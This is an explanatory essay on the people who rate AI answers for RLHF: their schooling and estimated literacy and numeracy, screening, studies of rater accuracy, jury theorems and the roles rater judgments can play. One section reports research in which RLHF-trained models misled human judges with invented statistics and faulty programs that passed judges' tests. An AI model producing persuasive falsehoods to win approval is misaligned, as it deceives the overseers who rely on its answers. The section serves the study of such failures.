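The table compares these groups. "No degree" includes people who attended college or university without finishing. Where the shares do not add up to 100%, some people gave another answer or none.

| Pool | How chosen | People (number surveyed) | Countries | No degree | First degree | Higher degree |
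|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT raters, 2022 | Agreement with researchers; written answers | About 40 (19) | Ten nationalities | 11% | 53% | 37% |
| Anthropic raters, 2022 | Most prolific MTurk workers | 28 main raters (28) | US | 18% | 57% | 14% |
| LaMDA safety raters, 2022 | Vendor, aiming for a representative mix | 116 | US | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| LaMDA conversation writers, 2022 | Employees, volunteers and crowdworkers | 126 (most) | US | 6% | 47% | 44% |
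| Llama 2 raters, 2023 | Tests of reading, writing and agreement | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Anthropic red-teamers, 2022 | Open recruitment on MTurk and Upwork | 324 (115) | US | 35% | 54% | 10% |
| STAR red-teamers and judges, 2024 | Spread of gender and ethnicity; some specialists | 313 (about 280) | US | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| PRISM, 2023 | Fluent English; census or regional quotas | 1,500 (1,500) | Residents of 38 countries | 41% | 42% | 16% |
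| Community Alignment raters, 2026 | Labelling platform; training and attention tests | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Schooling affected pay; no balancing | – | – |
| Community Alignment survey, 2026 | YouGov sample | 15,000 | Same five | Matched to population | – | – |

Small differences between the rows mean little. Google counted a two-year associate degree as a college degree, while other surveys may not have, so its 23% would probably be higher under a stricter definition. In the InstructGPT row, ten percentage points is two people.

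A more serious problem is that the lowest category on the Google and Anthropic forms was "High school or some college". Someone who had left school at 15 would have had to tick the wrong box or skip the question, so these surveys could not have identified people with very little schooling. The InstructGPT and PRISM surveys did offer lower options. None of the 19 InstructGPT respondents chose them, and 43 of the 1,500 PRISM respondents did.

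Two other groups in the comparison by Kirk and colleagues fit the general pattern. About 14% of the 21 people who rated summaries for OpenAI in 2020 had no degree. The comparison lists none without a degree among the 533 British raters who worked on Sparrow, a 2022 DeepMind dialogue model. That would be surprising in so large a group, so the zero may come from how the answers were grouped.

The table also suggests that selection happens in stages. People who take paid work on these platforms are already better educated than average, as Anthropic's red-teamers show. Picking the most prolific workers, or those who pass a writing test, probably narrows the group further. PRISM included a wider range of people, mainly by recruiting many more of them in many more places, but very few of its participants had left school early.

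### Specialists and AI judges

Since 2025, developers seem to have relied less on general crowds and more on paid specialists and AI judges, although no published figures show how much each is used. Two signs of this are the "experienced professionals" behind some of GPT-6 Astra's training examples and the experts who write or check scoring guides. Using specialists makes sense once models can do most things that an average crowdworker could check. For example, a developer will want a doctor to judge which of two replies about a rash is correct, even though someone with no medical training may be able to tell which is kinder.

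Pay is a rough sign of the change. Anthropic's MTurk red-teamers earned at least $15 to $19 an hour in 2022 and PRISM's participants earned £9, while Community Alignment paid $28 to $90. The tasks and countries differ, so these figures don't measure wage growth. But the platform set Community Alignment's rates according to raters' education, even though the project was designed to broaden the range of people taking part. The published account doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that people with more education can earn more elsewhere.

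AI judges can replace human ones even in research on human diversity. In part of their study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could learn different sets of values from PRISM's conversations. For this experiment, they discarded the ratings from PRISM's almost 1,400 participants and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, choose the answer that better fitted a given value. Using a single fixed judge let them isolate the effect of the answers on offer. On 120 comparisons that people had labelled by hand, GPT-4o agreed with them 86% of the time on one pair of values and 78% on another.

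Errors by AI judges can also follow social patterns. PRISM's participants described their ethnicity in their own words, and Kirk and colleagues first asked a version of GPT-4 to sort the descriptions into groups. The model labelled people who wrote "american" as white. Two of the researchers then checked the labels by hand. Kirk and colleagues also observe that the cost and inconvenience of research with people make it more tempting to simulate their answers with a model. A developer under commercial pressure presumably feels that temptation more strongly.

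### Who writes the rules

Even less is known about the people who write the rules for raters and AI judges. Google's research team wrote LaMDA's safety rules itself, and Thoppilan and colleagues describe its members only as having "a wide variety of disciplinary, cultural and professional backgrounds". The STAR project tested a model against Google's content policy. The policy's specific rules are mostly secret, and participants saw simplified versions of them. Anthropic does publish Claude's constitution. Except in a few experiments where members of the public wrote the rules, company staff and the advisers they choose write these documents. Most of them probably have a degree, though no developer appears to have published figures.

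Rule-writers can make a rater's skill irrelevant. LaMDA was supposed to avoid, among other things, financial advice about loans and banking. If the two answers about credit card debt had come from LaMDA, a rater who applied the rule strictly might have marked both the correct £1,268 and the wrong £1,240 as unsafe, whether or not the rater could do the sum. The research team would already have decided that cardholders should not get this kind of help from the system.

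The rules also determine what counts as a rater's mistake. OpenAI, Google and Meta checked their raters' answers against those of their own staff or specialists. This is sensible for facts and clear company policies, but on contested questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, it makes a small team's opinion the standard for a larger and slightly more varied group.

### What developers disclose now

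Companies seem to have disclosed less since 2022 about the workers who help train commercial models. Anthropic's 2022 paper included a table of its raters' age, gender, ethnicity and schooling. For Claude 3, in 2024, the company said only that it works with data platforms that engage and manage the workers, and listed the workers' tasks. *Decoding Alignment* reports a similar statement in the 2025 document for Claude 4. OpenAI's "experienced professionals" could mean bookkeepers or surgeons. An outsider couldn't use either company's description to compare these workers with the adult population.

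Outsourcing may be part of the reason, since a developer may never learn what schooling workers have when another company recruits and manages them. But the Community Alignment platform must have known, because it set pay by education, and a developer could require that information in the contract. Commercial secrecy is another possible reason, since competitors would learn something about a model's training from a list of the specialists who worked on it.

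*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) audits how papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025 describe the raters who labelled their data. It records, among other things, whether each paper gives the raters' age, nationality, country of residence and education. To count as reporting education, a paper normally has to give levels or fields of study, but describing the raters as highly expert also counts. A paper that mentioned only "expert annotators" could therefore qualify, so any total based on this rule will probably overstate how often a reader can find out what schooling the raters had.

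None of the published profiles of these groups includes a literacy or numeracy score. PRISM comes closest, reporting participants' own ratings of their English, but a native speaker can have low literacy, and someone with basic English may read very well in Portuguese. Community Alignment's attention tests checked whether people were concentrating, not how well they read. Meta tested reading comprehension, so it must have had a score for every Llama 2 candidate who reached that test, and it could have published the distribution without naming anyone. Numeracy is a larger gap, since no developer is known to have tested it, and it matters most for a rater who has to choose between £1,268 and £1,240.

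## Estimating the judges' skills from their schooling

Raters report their schooling, while the Survey of Adult Skills measures the population with a test, so comparing the two takes a conversion. The survey makes one possible because it also records how far each person went in education. For each level of schooling, multiply the share of raters at that level by the share of adults at that level who have low literacy, then add up the results:

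Expected low-literacy share = Σ (group's share of the pool × share of that group at or below Level 1)

### Low literacy at each level of schooling

The OECD's *Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* gives average rates for people aged 25 to 64. For the United States, the University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in the United States* (2025) gives the schooling of adults with low literacy, rather than the rate of low literacy at each level of schooling. In 2023, 27.0% of US adults had low literacy. People with a tertiary qualification (a two-year associate degree or higher) made up 20.8% of this group and 43.0% of all adults. Graduates with low literacy were therefore 5.6% of all adults (0.270 × 20.8%), or 13% of graduates (5.6 / 43.0).

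National University's *Where Are Adult Literacy Challenges Most Concentrated?* has finer categories but relies mainly on tests from 2012 to 2017. The table shows the share of adults with low literacy in all three sources.

| Schooling | OECD average, 2023 | US, 2023 | US, mainly 2012–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not complete upper secondary | 61% | 55% | 55% |
| Upper secondary (high school) | 30% | 32% | 31% (14% for those with some college) |
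| Tertiary | 13% | 13% | 5% (bachelor's degree or higher) |

### What the conversion gives

Google's safety raters for LaMDA are the best US group for this estimate, because Google counted associate degrees as college degrees, as the survey does. In 2023, 32% of US adults without a degree had low literacy, as did 13% of those with one. Of every 100 raters, 23 had no degree and 77 did, so at those rates about seven of the first group and ten of the second would have low literacy. That is about 17%, or about 20 of the 116 raters, compared with 27% of US adults. The same calculation gives about 20% for Anthropic's red-teamers, about 35% of whom had no degree.

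The result for InstructGPT is only an illustration, because just 19 contractors, of ten nationalities, reported their schooling. Two had finished only high school and 17 had degrees. Applying the OECD's average rates for these two groups gives (2 × 30% + 17 × 13%) / 19, or about 15%. Graduates average 283 points in literacy and adults with only upper secondary education about 250, so a group with this schooling would average about 280, which is 20 points above the average for all adults.

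These estimates are closer to the population's share than the raters' schooling might suggest. The formula can't give less than 13% for any group, because that is the share among graduates. If Google had replaced every LaMDA rater who lacked a degree with a typical graduate, the estimate would have fallen only from 17% to 13%. If the true share was much lower than 13%, as seems likely for some groups, something other than schooling must explain it.

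### How well schooling predicts skill

The OECD's *Who are the adults with low foundational skills?* measured how well schooling predicts a low score in literacy or numeracy. Someone told only the schooling of two randomly chosen adults, one with low skills and one without, would guess correctly which was which about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding their occupation, parents' education, language and other background details raises the figure only to 78%. The OECD also describes "unexpected underperformers", who have low skills despite a favourable background. Among graduates, 16% score low in at least one of the two skills.

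The skill that goes with a qualification also varies widely between countries. Adults in Finland with only upper secondary education average 288 points in literacy, according to the OECD, while graduates in Chile average 249. If we assume that scores follow a normal distribution, we can estimate the approximate share of adults with low literacy from the average. Across all adults, the mean is 260 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 55. The cut-off for low literacy, 226, is 0.62 standard deviations below the mean, and 26.8% of a normal distribution lies below that point. The observed share is 26%, so the approximation works well for the whole population. It is a little less accurate for graduates, giving 15% where the survey found 13%.

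On this approximation, about 13% of Finns with only upper secondary education have low literacy, the same as among graduates in the average OECD country. The share is about 34% among Chilean graduates and about 5% among Finnish graduates, based on the Finnish graduates' average score of 314. A pool of only graduates could therefore have a low-literacy share from about 5% to 34%, depending on where they studied.

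Lacking a degree is also a stronger sign of low skills in some countries than in others. After adjustment for age, language, family background and similar factors, Americans who stopped at upper secondary education are about 30 percentage points more likely than those with a degree to have low literacy or numeracy skills, compared with nine points in Finland. This is one reason to prefer American rates of low skills when estimating the skills of American raters.

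The date of the test makes a large difference too. The University of Hamburg's figures imply that 4% or 5% of US graduates had low literacy in 2012, about a third of the 2023 rate. *Highlights From the U.S. PIAAC Cycle 2 Results*, by AIR, a research organisation that helped prepare the American reports, notes that literacy scores fell at every level of education between 2017 and 2023. With National University's older rates, the estimate for LaMDA's raters would be 7% to 11%, depending on how many of those without a degree had attended college. The 2023 rates seem the better choice for people who were working in 2022, although changes to the test may account for some of the rise in low literacy.

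Numeracy matters more than literacy for the credit card question, and a degree is less reassuring about numeracy. Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics average 304 points in numeracy, and other graduates average 285. Using the standard deviation for all adults, 58, the normal approximation gives low numeracy for about 9% of the first group and 15% of the second. But about 31% of the first group and 44% of the second would score below 276, the start of Level 3, which the card calculation probably requires. Even a pool of graduates only would probably include many people with less than an even chance of working out £1,268 on their own.

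### Why raters may differ from other graduates

The formula is accurate only if raters read about as well as other people with the same schooling. There are reasons to expect a difference in either direction.

The 2023 survey did not cover the Philippines or Bangladesh, the home countries of many InstructGPT contractors. Reading in a second language can also lower a score. Among graduates in the OECD's data, immigrants who don't speak the country's language at home score 41 points lower in literacy than native-born adults with native-born parents. Subtracting 41 from the graduate average of 283 gives 242. Under the normal approximation, 39% of a group with that average would score below the cut-off.

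That is almost certainly too pessimistic for these contractors. The immigrants in the survey include recent arrivals who may rarely use the language they were tested in, while the contractors had applied for work in English and done well on OpenAI's writing test. Some contractors may have read English more slowly than native speakers with the same degree, but few people with low literacy are likely to have done well on the writing test.

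Screening of this kind probably lowers the share with low literacy more than schooling does. Suppose 100 people with the InstructGPT contractors' schooling apply for the job, and 15 of them have low literacy. If a written test passes 20% of those 15 and 80% of the other 85, then 3 of the 71 people who pass, or about 4%, have low literacy. These pass rates are invented, but a test that requires careful written answers would have to be very bad at detecting weak reading to leave the share near 15%. Meta's test of grammar and reading comprehension for Llama 2 should have brought the share close to zero.

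Anthropic did not select its red-teamers by a reading test, but people who find reading slow or unpleasant are less likely to choose a job that consists of reading and writing. The true share of such people among the red-teamers is therefore probably below 20%, though perhaps not by much.

Low response rates affect the estimate less than the choice of conversion rates or the effect of screening does. Roughly 21 of InstructGPT's contractors did not answer the survey about their background. The estimate before screening would be 14% if all of them had degrees, and 23% if none did but all had finished secondary school. The second case is unlikely, and even 23% is slightly below the OECD average.

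### Direct tests of online workers

Testing raters would be much better than inferring their skills from their schooling. Psychologists have often tested the numeracy of workers on MTurk, because they can recruit many people there cheaply. But the results are hard to compare with the population's because the tests measure different things on different scales.

*Measuring Risk Literacy* (Cokely, Galesic and colleagues, 2012) introduced the Berlin Numeracy Test, which has four questions about chance and proportion. One describes a town of 1,000 people, 500 of whom sing in a choir. There are 100 men in the choir and 300 men outside it, and the question is how likely a randomly chosen man is to be a member. The answer is 25%, because 100 of the town's 400 men sing in the choir. The researchers ran 21 studies with 5,336 people, some of them MTurk workers, in 15 countries.

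A low score on this test does not mean low numeracy in PIAAC's sense. Cokely and colleagues designed it to distinguish between well-educated people, who tended to get nearly everything right on earlier tests. They developed it with 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former university students, who answered 89% of the questions correctly on an older 11-question test but only 41% on the new one. The weakest quarter averaged zero out of four. An MTurk worker who also scored zero might still be able to do the two-step calculations that PIAAC places at Level 2.

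Easier tests have the opposite problem. Cokely and colleagues cite research in which most people in representative samples from the United States and Germany got most of the questions right. Good scores on such questions would hardly distinguish online workers from the public. On the older test, though, about a fifth of a group of well-educated adults in North Carolina failed questions about the size of a risk.

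Some MTurk workers take part in so many studies that they recognise the questions, which can inflate their scores. Some researchers also admit only people who have completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more, so their results describe experienced workers rather than everyone on the site. No published study appears to have scored online workers' reading or numeracy on the PIAAC scale.

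### A plausible range

Probably between 2% and 20% of people in the groups considered here had low literacy, compared with 26% of adults in the average OECD country and 27% in the United States. The top of the range is the estimate for Anthropic's red-teamers based on their schooling. The bottom comes from applying the older US rates to InstructGPT's contractors, which gives about 8%, and then assuming that a screening test as effective as the one in the example lowered this to 2%. Groups that passed demanding written tests are probably near the bottom. The range reflects a judgement about which assumptions are reasonable, not a statistical margin of error.

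Low numeracy was probably more common than low literacy among the screened groups, because a reading test screens for numeracy only indirectly, in that people who pass it tend to be better with numbers too. For graduates outside science and technology, a reasonable starting point is the normal approximation's estimate that about 15% have low numeracy.

A short test would narrow the range more than a better survey of schooling could. A developer could give its raters a few reading and number questions whose difficulty on the PIAAC scale is already known, and publish how many reached each level. This could be quick, since the Berlin test typically takes about three minutes. It would also fit existing practice. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), a paper on what AI developers could learn from survey research, notes that language projects commonly require workers to pass an initial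 quiz or do well on test items hidden among the real ones.

Even without testing raters, developers could improve the estimate by reporting raters' schooling by country, along with their first language. A reader could then apply American rates to the American raters and see how many of the others were judging answers in a language they had learned later. The form should also have a box for people who did not finish secondary school. The OECD finds that 61% of such adults have low literacy, so even a few of them would noticeably change the estimate for a small pool.

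## What a judgment requires, and whether skill improves it

Some raters read poorly or struggle with percentages, and how much this matters depends on what developers ask them to judge. To compare answers, a rater may have to understand the instructions, understand the answers, and know whether the answers are true. Literacy helps most with the first two. The third may take arithmetic, specialist knowledge or just the time to look something up, and a rater who understands the instructions and the answers can still fail at it.

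### The reading involved in rating

OpenAI published part of the instructions that its contractors followed when they evaluated the finished InstructGPT models. The contractors had to judge whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most requests truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. They could rank a more helpful answer above a more truthful or harmless one only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the request did not concern a high-stakes matter such as a loan application, therapy, or medical or legal advice. If two answers were about equally helpful but had different faults, they had to decide which answer was more likely to harm the user, and mark a tie if they couldn't tell.

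Contractors had to do more than apply this rule. They scored each answer from 1 to 7, answered up to 11 yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it expressed a moral judgment), and then ranked all the answers to the request. When they produced training data, they ranked four to nine answers at a time, so a set of nine could require nine scores and 99 yes-or-no labels as well as the ranking. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first at that stage, so anyone who worked on both stages had to switch to a nearly opposite order of priorities.

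The OECD's descriptions of the literacy levels allow a rough comparison with this task. Adults at Level 2 can consider more than one criterion when choosing a response. At Level 3 they can compare several pieces of information for relevance or credibility, and the hardest tasks at that level involve several criteria with little guidance. At Level 4, tasks often include conditions that affect the right response, and people may have to sort complex claims. Picking the better of two short answers, with no rule to apply, looks like a Level 2 task. The InstructGPT rule has an exception with three conditions, two of which depend on the vague words "much" and "slightly", so it looks more like Level 3 with some features of Level 4. About 57% of adults in the participating countries score below Level 3. This comparison is only an interpretation of the descriptions, and nobody appears to have measured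 the difficulty of a rating task on the PIAAC scale.

The comparison may exaggerate the difficulty for an experienced rater. People who take the survey meet each task once, while the contractors applied similar rules repeatedly, and OpenAI rewrote instructions that proved confusing. All 19 contractors who answered a questionnaire about the work agreed that the instructions were clear, 11 of them strongly. But they had already passed OpenAI's screening, so their answers are weak evidence of how clear the instructions would have been to someone who had failed it.

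Some judgments need hardly any reading, and the amount can depend on how the developer sets up the question. If a developer plays two spoken replies to a complaint about a late parcel and asks which was ruder, the listener has to follow the speech and know how people normally talk in that situation. An adult who reads with difficulty may know that as well as anyone. In a similar written task, OpenAI's contractors rated how rude or disrespectful a continuation of a sentence was, from 0 to 2. OpenAI then made the task harder by asking for a second score, for how much ruder the continuation was than the opening would lead a reader to expect.

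The credit card example shows that a rater can understand the instructions and the answers without knowing which answer is true. A rater who applies the InstructGPT rule would probably treat a question about debt as high-stakes and put truth first. But if the rater multiplies 2% by twelve, they will think £1,240 is correct and £1,268 is a mistake, and will choose the wrong answer while following the rule. Clearer instructions or better reading wouldn't prevent this error.

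### Education and accuracy

Few researchers have compared the accuracy of raters with different amounts of schooling. Pei and Jurgens, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people on Prolific. The sample matched the US population on sex, age and race, but not education. Their dataset, POPQUORN, covers four tasks, including a reading comprehension task with an answer key.

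In that task, 459 people each read ten passages and highlighted the words that answered a question about each one. Of the 1,000 questions in the set, 305 had no answer in the passage. Pei and Jurgens scored the overlap between the highlighted words and the official answer using F1, which runs from 0 to 1. If the official answer is "Paris" and someone highlights "in Paris", the score is 0.67, because they highlighted the whole answer but only half of the highlighted words belong to it.

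People with a graduate degree scored 0.060 higher than people with a high-school education, after adjusting for age, gender, race and question. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.001). People with only a college degree scored 0.027 higher than the high-school group, which could more easily be chance (p = 0.068). Both differences are small. People aged 50 to 54 scored 0.116 higher than those aged 18 to 25, nearly twice the difference for a graduate degree.

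Reading skill itself probably makes more difference than these figures suggest. Schooling is only a loose guide to skill, and everyone in the sample had signed up for a site where much of the work involves reading, so the weakest readers at each level of schooling were probably missing. Pei and Jurgens also checked 50 questions on which people had lost marks and found eight where the crowdworkers were right and the answer key was wrong.

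Education had less effect on judgments of offensiveness. A separate group of 262 people each rated 50 Reddit comments on a scale from 1 to 5. Compared with people who had finished only high school, college graduates rated comments 0.015 points lower and people with graduate degrees rated them 0.052 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Black participants rated the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive than white participants did.

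When 506 people rated the politeness of work emails, those with college or graduate degrees gave scores about 0.14 points lower than those with a high-school education, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Politeness has no answer key, so the graduates can't be called more accurate. They applied a stricter standard, which Pei and Jurgens link to social status. A model trained on graduates' scores might learn to write more formally than people without degrees would want.

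### Skilled readers and convincing mistakes

Even strong readers accept many wrong answers when they have little time and the answers are persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 native English speakers with experience in reading and answering questions, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each judge saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. At 250 words a minute, a judge could read only about a fifth of a passage in that time.

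In a second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They could run it and write their own tests. In both tasks, the researchers paid the judges more for correct judgments.

Wen and colleagues compared answers from the same model before and after RLHF. The table gives the share of wrong answers that judges accepted as correct, and the share of all their judgments that were wrong. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments of that task and the other on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots.

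| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgments mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

With the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than a coin toss. They worked at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers had become more convincing. Some cited invented statistics that sounded authoritative, and others stayed consistent where the earlier version's had been contradictory. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, and some passed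 every test the judges wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast serious doubt on part of this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that roughly 87% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model received none of the passage. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound right but not to be right. When they supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step, its accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the study with human judges.

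*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who defended the missing passage as a deliberate choice because real judges with limited time can't check a long article either. But a developer who wanted a truthful model would be unlikely to hide the evidence from both the model and its scorer, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The programming result is more reliable. Training also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

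The critique weakens the experiment's findings about people much less. Whatever made the model persuasive, 35 experienced readers accepted about two thirds of its wrong answers after RLHF, and more than 40% even before it. Wen and colleagues did not compare judges of different ability, so it is unknown whether weaker readers would have done worse, or whether three minutes was too short for skill to matter much.

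Tone alone can hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to answer in an assertive, cautious, simple or complex style. Native English speakers on Prolific, who were not shown these instructions, then marked the answers for factual errors and other faults. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rate.

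| Style of answer | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Even if every error they reported was real, the crowdworkers caught only about 20% of the errors in ordinary answers and about 9% in assertive ones. They caught up to 57% in cautious answers, though those also had fewer errors, partly because they were shorter. The exact ratios are uncertain because the researchers checked only a sample and knew what they were looking for, but these limitations don't easily explain such a wide gap between assertive and cautious answers.

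These crowdworkers could probably have found more errors. In an earlier experiment, a similar pool passed more than 97% of attention checks, so most people were reading the text. The instructions also told these workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the researchers paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. That is very little time to read two answers, look up their claims and check each answer for several kinds of fault. A better reader would need somewhat less time, but a developer could probably find more errors by paying for ten minutes per pair than by requiring workers to have a degree.

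Errors also had little effect on people's overall scores. Hosking and colleagues had a different group rate each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, because good answers often sound confident. But a reward model trained on such scores could learn to score confident answers higher even when their facts are wrong.

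### Adding more judges

One common remedy for unreliable judges is to use more of them. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for this in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each judge is right with probability p, independently of the others. With 15 judges, a majority needs at least eight correct votes, and the chance of getting them is:

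P(majority correct) = Σ C(15, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(15 − k), for k from 8 to 15

C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 15 judges are right. Adding judges makes the majority more accurate when each judge is right more often than wrong. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of 15 judges is right about 79% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. When each judge is wrong more often than right, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 15 is right about 21% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%.

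A modest change in individual accuracy can greatly change how often a majority vote is right. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues with the task-specific reward model, judges were right 57.1% of the time before RLHF and 41.5% afterwards. If their votes were independent and every question were equally hard, the majority of 15 such judges would be right about 71% of the time before and 25% afterwards. Skill would be most valuable when a little more of it could raise judges' accuracy from just below 50% to just above.

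But real votes are rarely independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that judges are independent just because they vote in secret and never meet. Anything that influences several judges at once, such as a misleading witness in a trial, makes them likely to go wrong together. For raters who compare AI answers, the most important shared influence is the text they all read. If an invented statistic convinces one rater, it will probably convince many others.

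Suppose that three quarters of questions come with straightforward answers, which each judge gets right 70% of the time, and the rest come with a persuasive wrong answer, which reduces each judge's accuracy to 30%. A single judge is still right 60% of the time overall (0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%). But a majority of 15 judges gets 95% of the straightforward questions right and only 5% of the misleading ones, for a total of 72.5%, compared with 79% if each judge were independently right 60% of the time on every question. With a thousand judges the total would be close to 75%, and adding more would not raise it above that, since the majority would already be right on nearly all of the straightforward questions and wrong on nearly all of the misleading ones. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove more generally that when all jurors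 see the same evidence, the accuracy of a large jury is limited by the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

A reward model pools thousands of comparisons, so mistakes that differ from rater to rater tend to cancel out. Mistakes that most raters share remain, and reinforcement learning can then amplify them. Agreement between raters is therefore poor evidence that they are right. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed well about which answers contained factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but a check by the researchers found that similar crowdworkers missed most of the errors. OpenAI selected contractors who agreed with its own researchers, which may also have made the contractors' mistakes more alike.

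Adding a somewhat weaker judge can therefore help if that judge makes different mistakes. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time but always err on the same questions have a correct majority 70% of the time. Three judges who are each right only 65% of the time, but err independently, have a correct majority about 72% of the time. This is a reason to include people with different jobs and experiences, as long as each is right more often than not, but not to add people who can only guess or who share a misconception about compound interest.

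### Questions that call for skill

These calculations all assume there is a correct answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the basic commitment of jury theorems. That assumption holds for whether £1,240 is the right total, but there may be no correct answer to whether a reply to a grieving relative should mention religion. A majority of 15 would then show only what most of those 15 prefer.

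Skill helps most when the evidence is in front of the rater, as when checking a summary against a tenancy agreement or a total calculated from an interest rate. Consistent with this, graduates did slightly better in POPQUORN's comprehension task. But the experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that skilled readers lose much of their advantage if they can't finish the text in time. When the facts lie outside the text, as with a drug dose or a point of law, general literacy mainly helps raters find and understand a source, and specialist knowledge probably matters more.

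A high literacy score does not make a rater more accurate on questions about how people react to an answer. If a developer wants to know whether users will find a reply rude, the users' own reactions are the evidence, and the graduates in POPQUORN simply reacted a little differently than other raters to the same emails. Strong readers may even be worse judges of whether a letter about benefits is clear, because they may not notice the difficulty of a sentence that would stop someone at Level 1. Whether skill gives anyone a better claim to decide what an AI system should value is a separate, moral question.

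In an ordinary preference comparison, such as the one between the two credit card answers, raters make a single choice based on both whether the figure is right and which reply is easier to follow. The developer could ask these questions separately, putting the first to people who can do the sum and the second to people who find such letters hard to read.

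## When it is right to choose judges by skill

Few people would object if a developer asked only raters who can do the sum to check whether £1,268 is the right total, but many more would object if it let only graduates decide whether a chatbot may discuss abortion. The developer selects by skill in both cases, so the difference must be in how it uses the judgments. Coyne distinguishes three roles a rater's judgment can have: extension, evidence and authority.

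### What a rater's judgment is for

When raters serve as an extension of the designers, they apply the designers' view to cases the designers have no time to judge. If a company wants its assistant to sound brisk, the rater's job is to guess which reply the company would call brisk. Designers who disagree with the rater's choice can overrule it.

When raters provide evidence, they tell the designers something the designers don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a drug is toxic at a certain dose, or public opinion, such as whether most people would find a word offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence make a mistake, even if they have the authority to ignore it.

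Under the authority model, raters have a right to share in the decision. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give the company a reason to act even when the company thinks they are wrong. A single crowdworker doesn't have this authority. A group could have it if its members were a random or representative selection of the population and, most likely, if the company had also agreed to be bound by its decisions. The developers that checked their early raters against their own staff had evidently not agreed to be bound by the raters' decisions.

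The table summarises what each role implies, following Coyne's analysis.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check their work | How to combine their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own answers | Usually a single verdict; disagreement is error |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | See whether they agree with one another | Usually a single verdict, such as the majority's |
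| Evidence about public opinion | A representative pool, or people who know the public's views well | Don't expect agreement | Keep the shares on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Don't expect agreement | Depends on what is fair |

Suppose 60 out of 100 raters call a joke offensive. If the developer wants to know what the public thinks, the answer is the 60-40 split, and recording only "offensive" loses much of that information. If the raters have the authority to decide, majority rule is the usual starting point. It is easier to defend when people who lose one vote have a fair chance of winning others, so a religious minority that loses every vote about religion has a reasonable complaint.

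For facts, a developer should also include some questions whose answers it has verified independently, since raters can agree on a mistake.

### Why screening for agreement matters

A developer can't select raters for agreement with its staff and then claim that they speak for the public. Coyne calls this combination "flatly inconsistent". Suppose 60% of the public would let an assistant joke about religion, 40% would not, and the developer's staff agree with the 60%. A screening test passes 90% of applicants who share the staff's view and 30% of those who don't. If 100 applicants mirror the public, 54 who favour allowing the jokes and 12 who oppose it will pass. The raters will then be 82% in favour, compared with 60% of the public. Recruiting more applicants would not help, because the test would still pass the two groups at different rates.

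InstructGPT's screening was of this kind, but OpenAI said openly that it was training the model towards its own researchers' preferences, so the method mostly suited the aim. The method becomes a problem when a company describes its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping the power to remove those who disagree. Coyne warns that responsibility for harm may then seem to pass to the raters, although the company still controls the result.

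Unclear instructions can mix the roles by accident. For example, OpenAI's contractors could have taken "harmless" to mean harmless by company policy, by community standards or in their own opinion. Coyne suggests this confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree.

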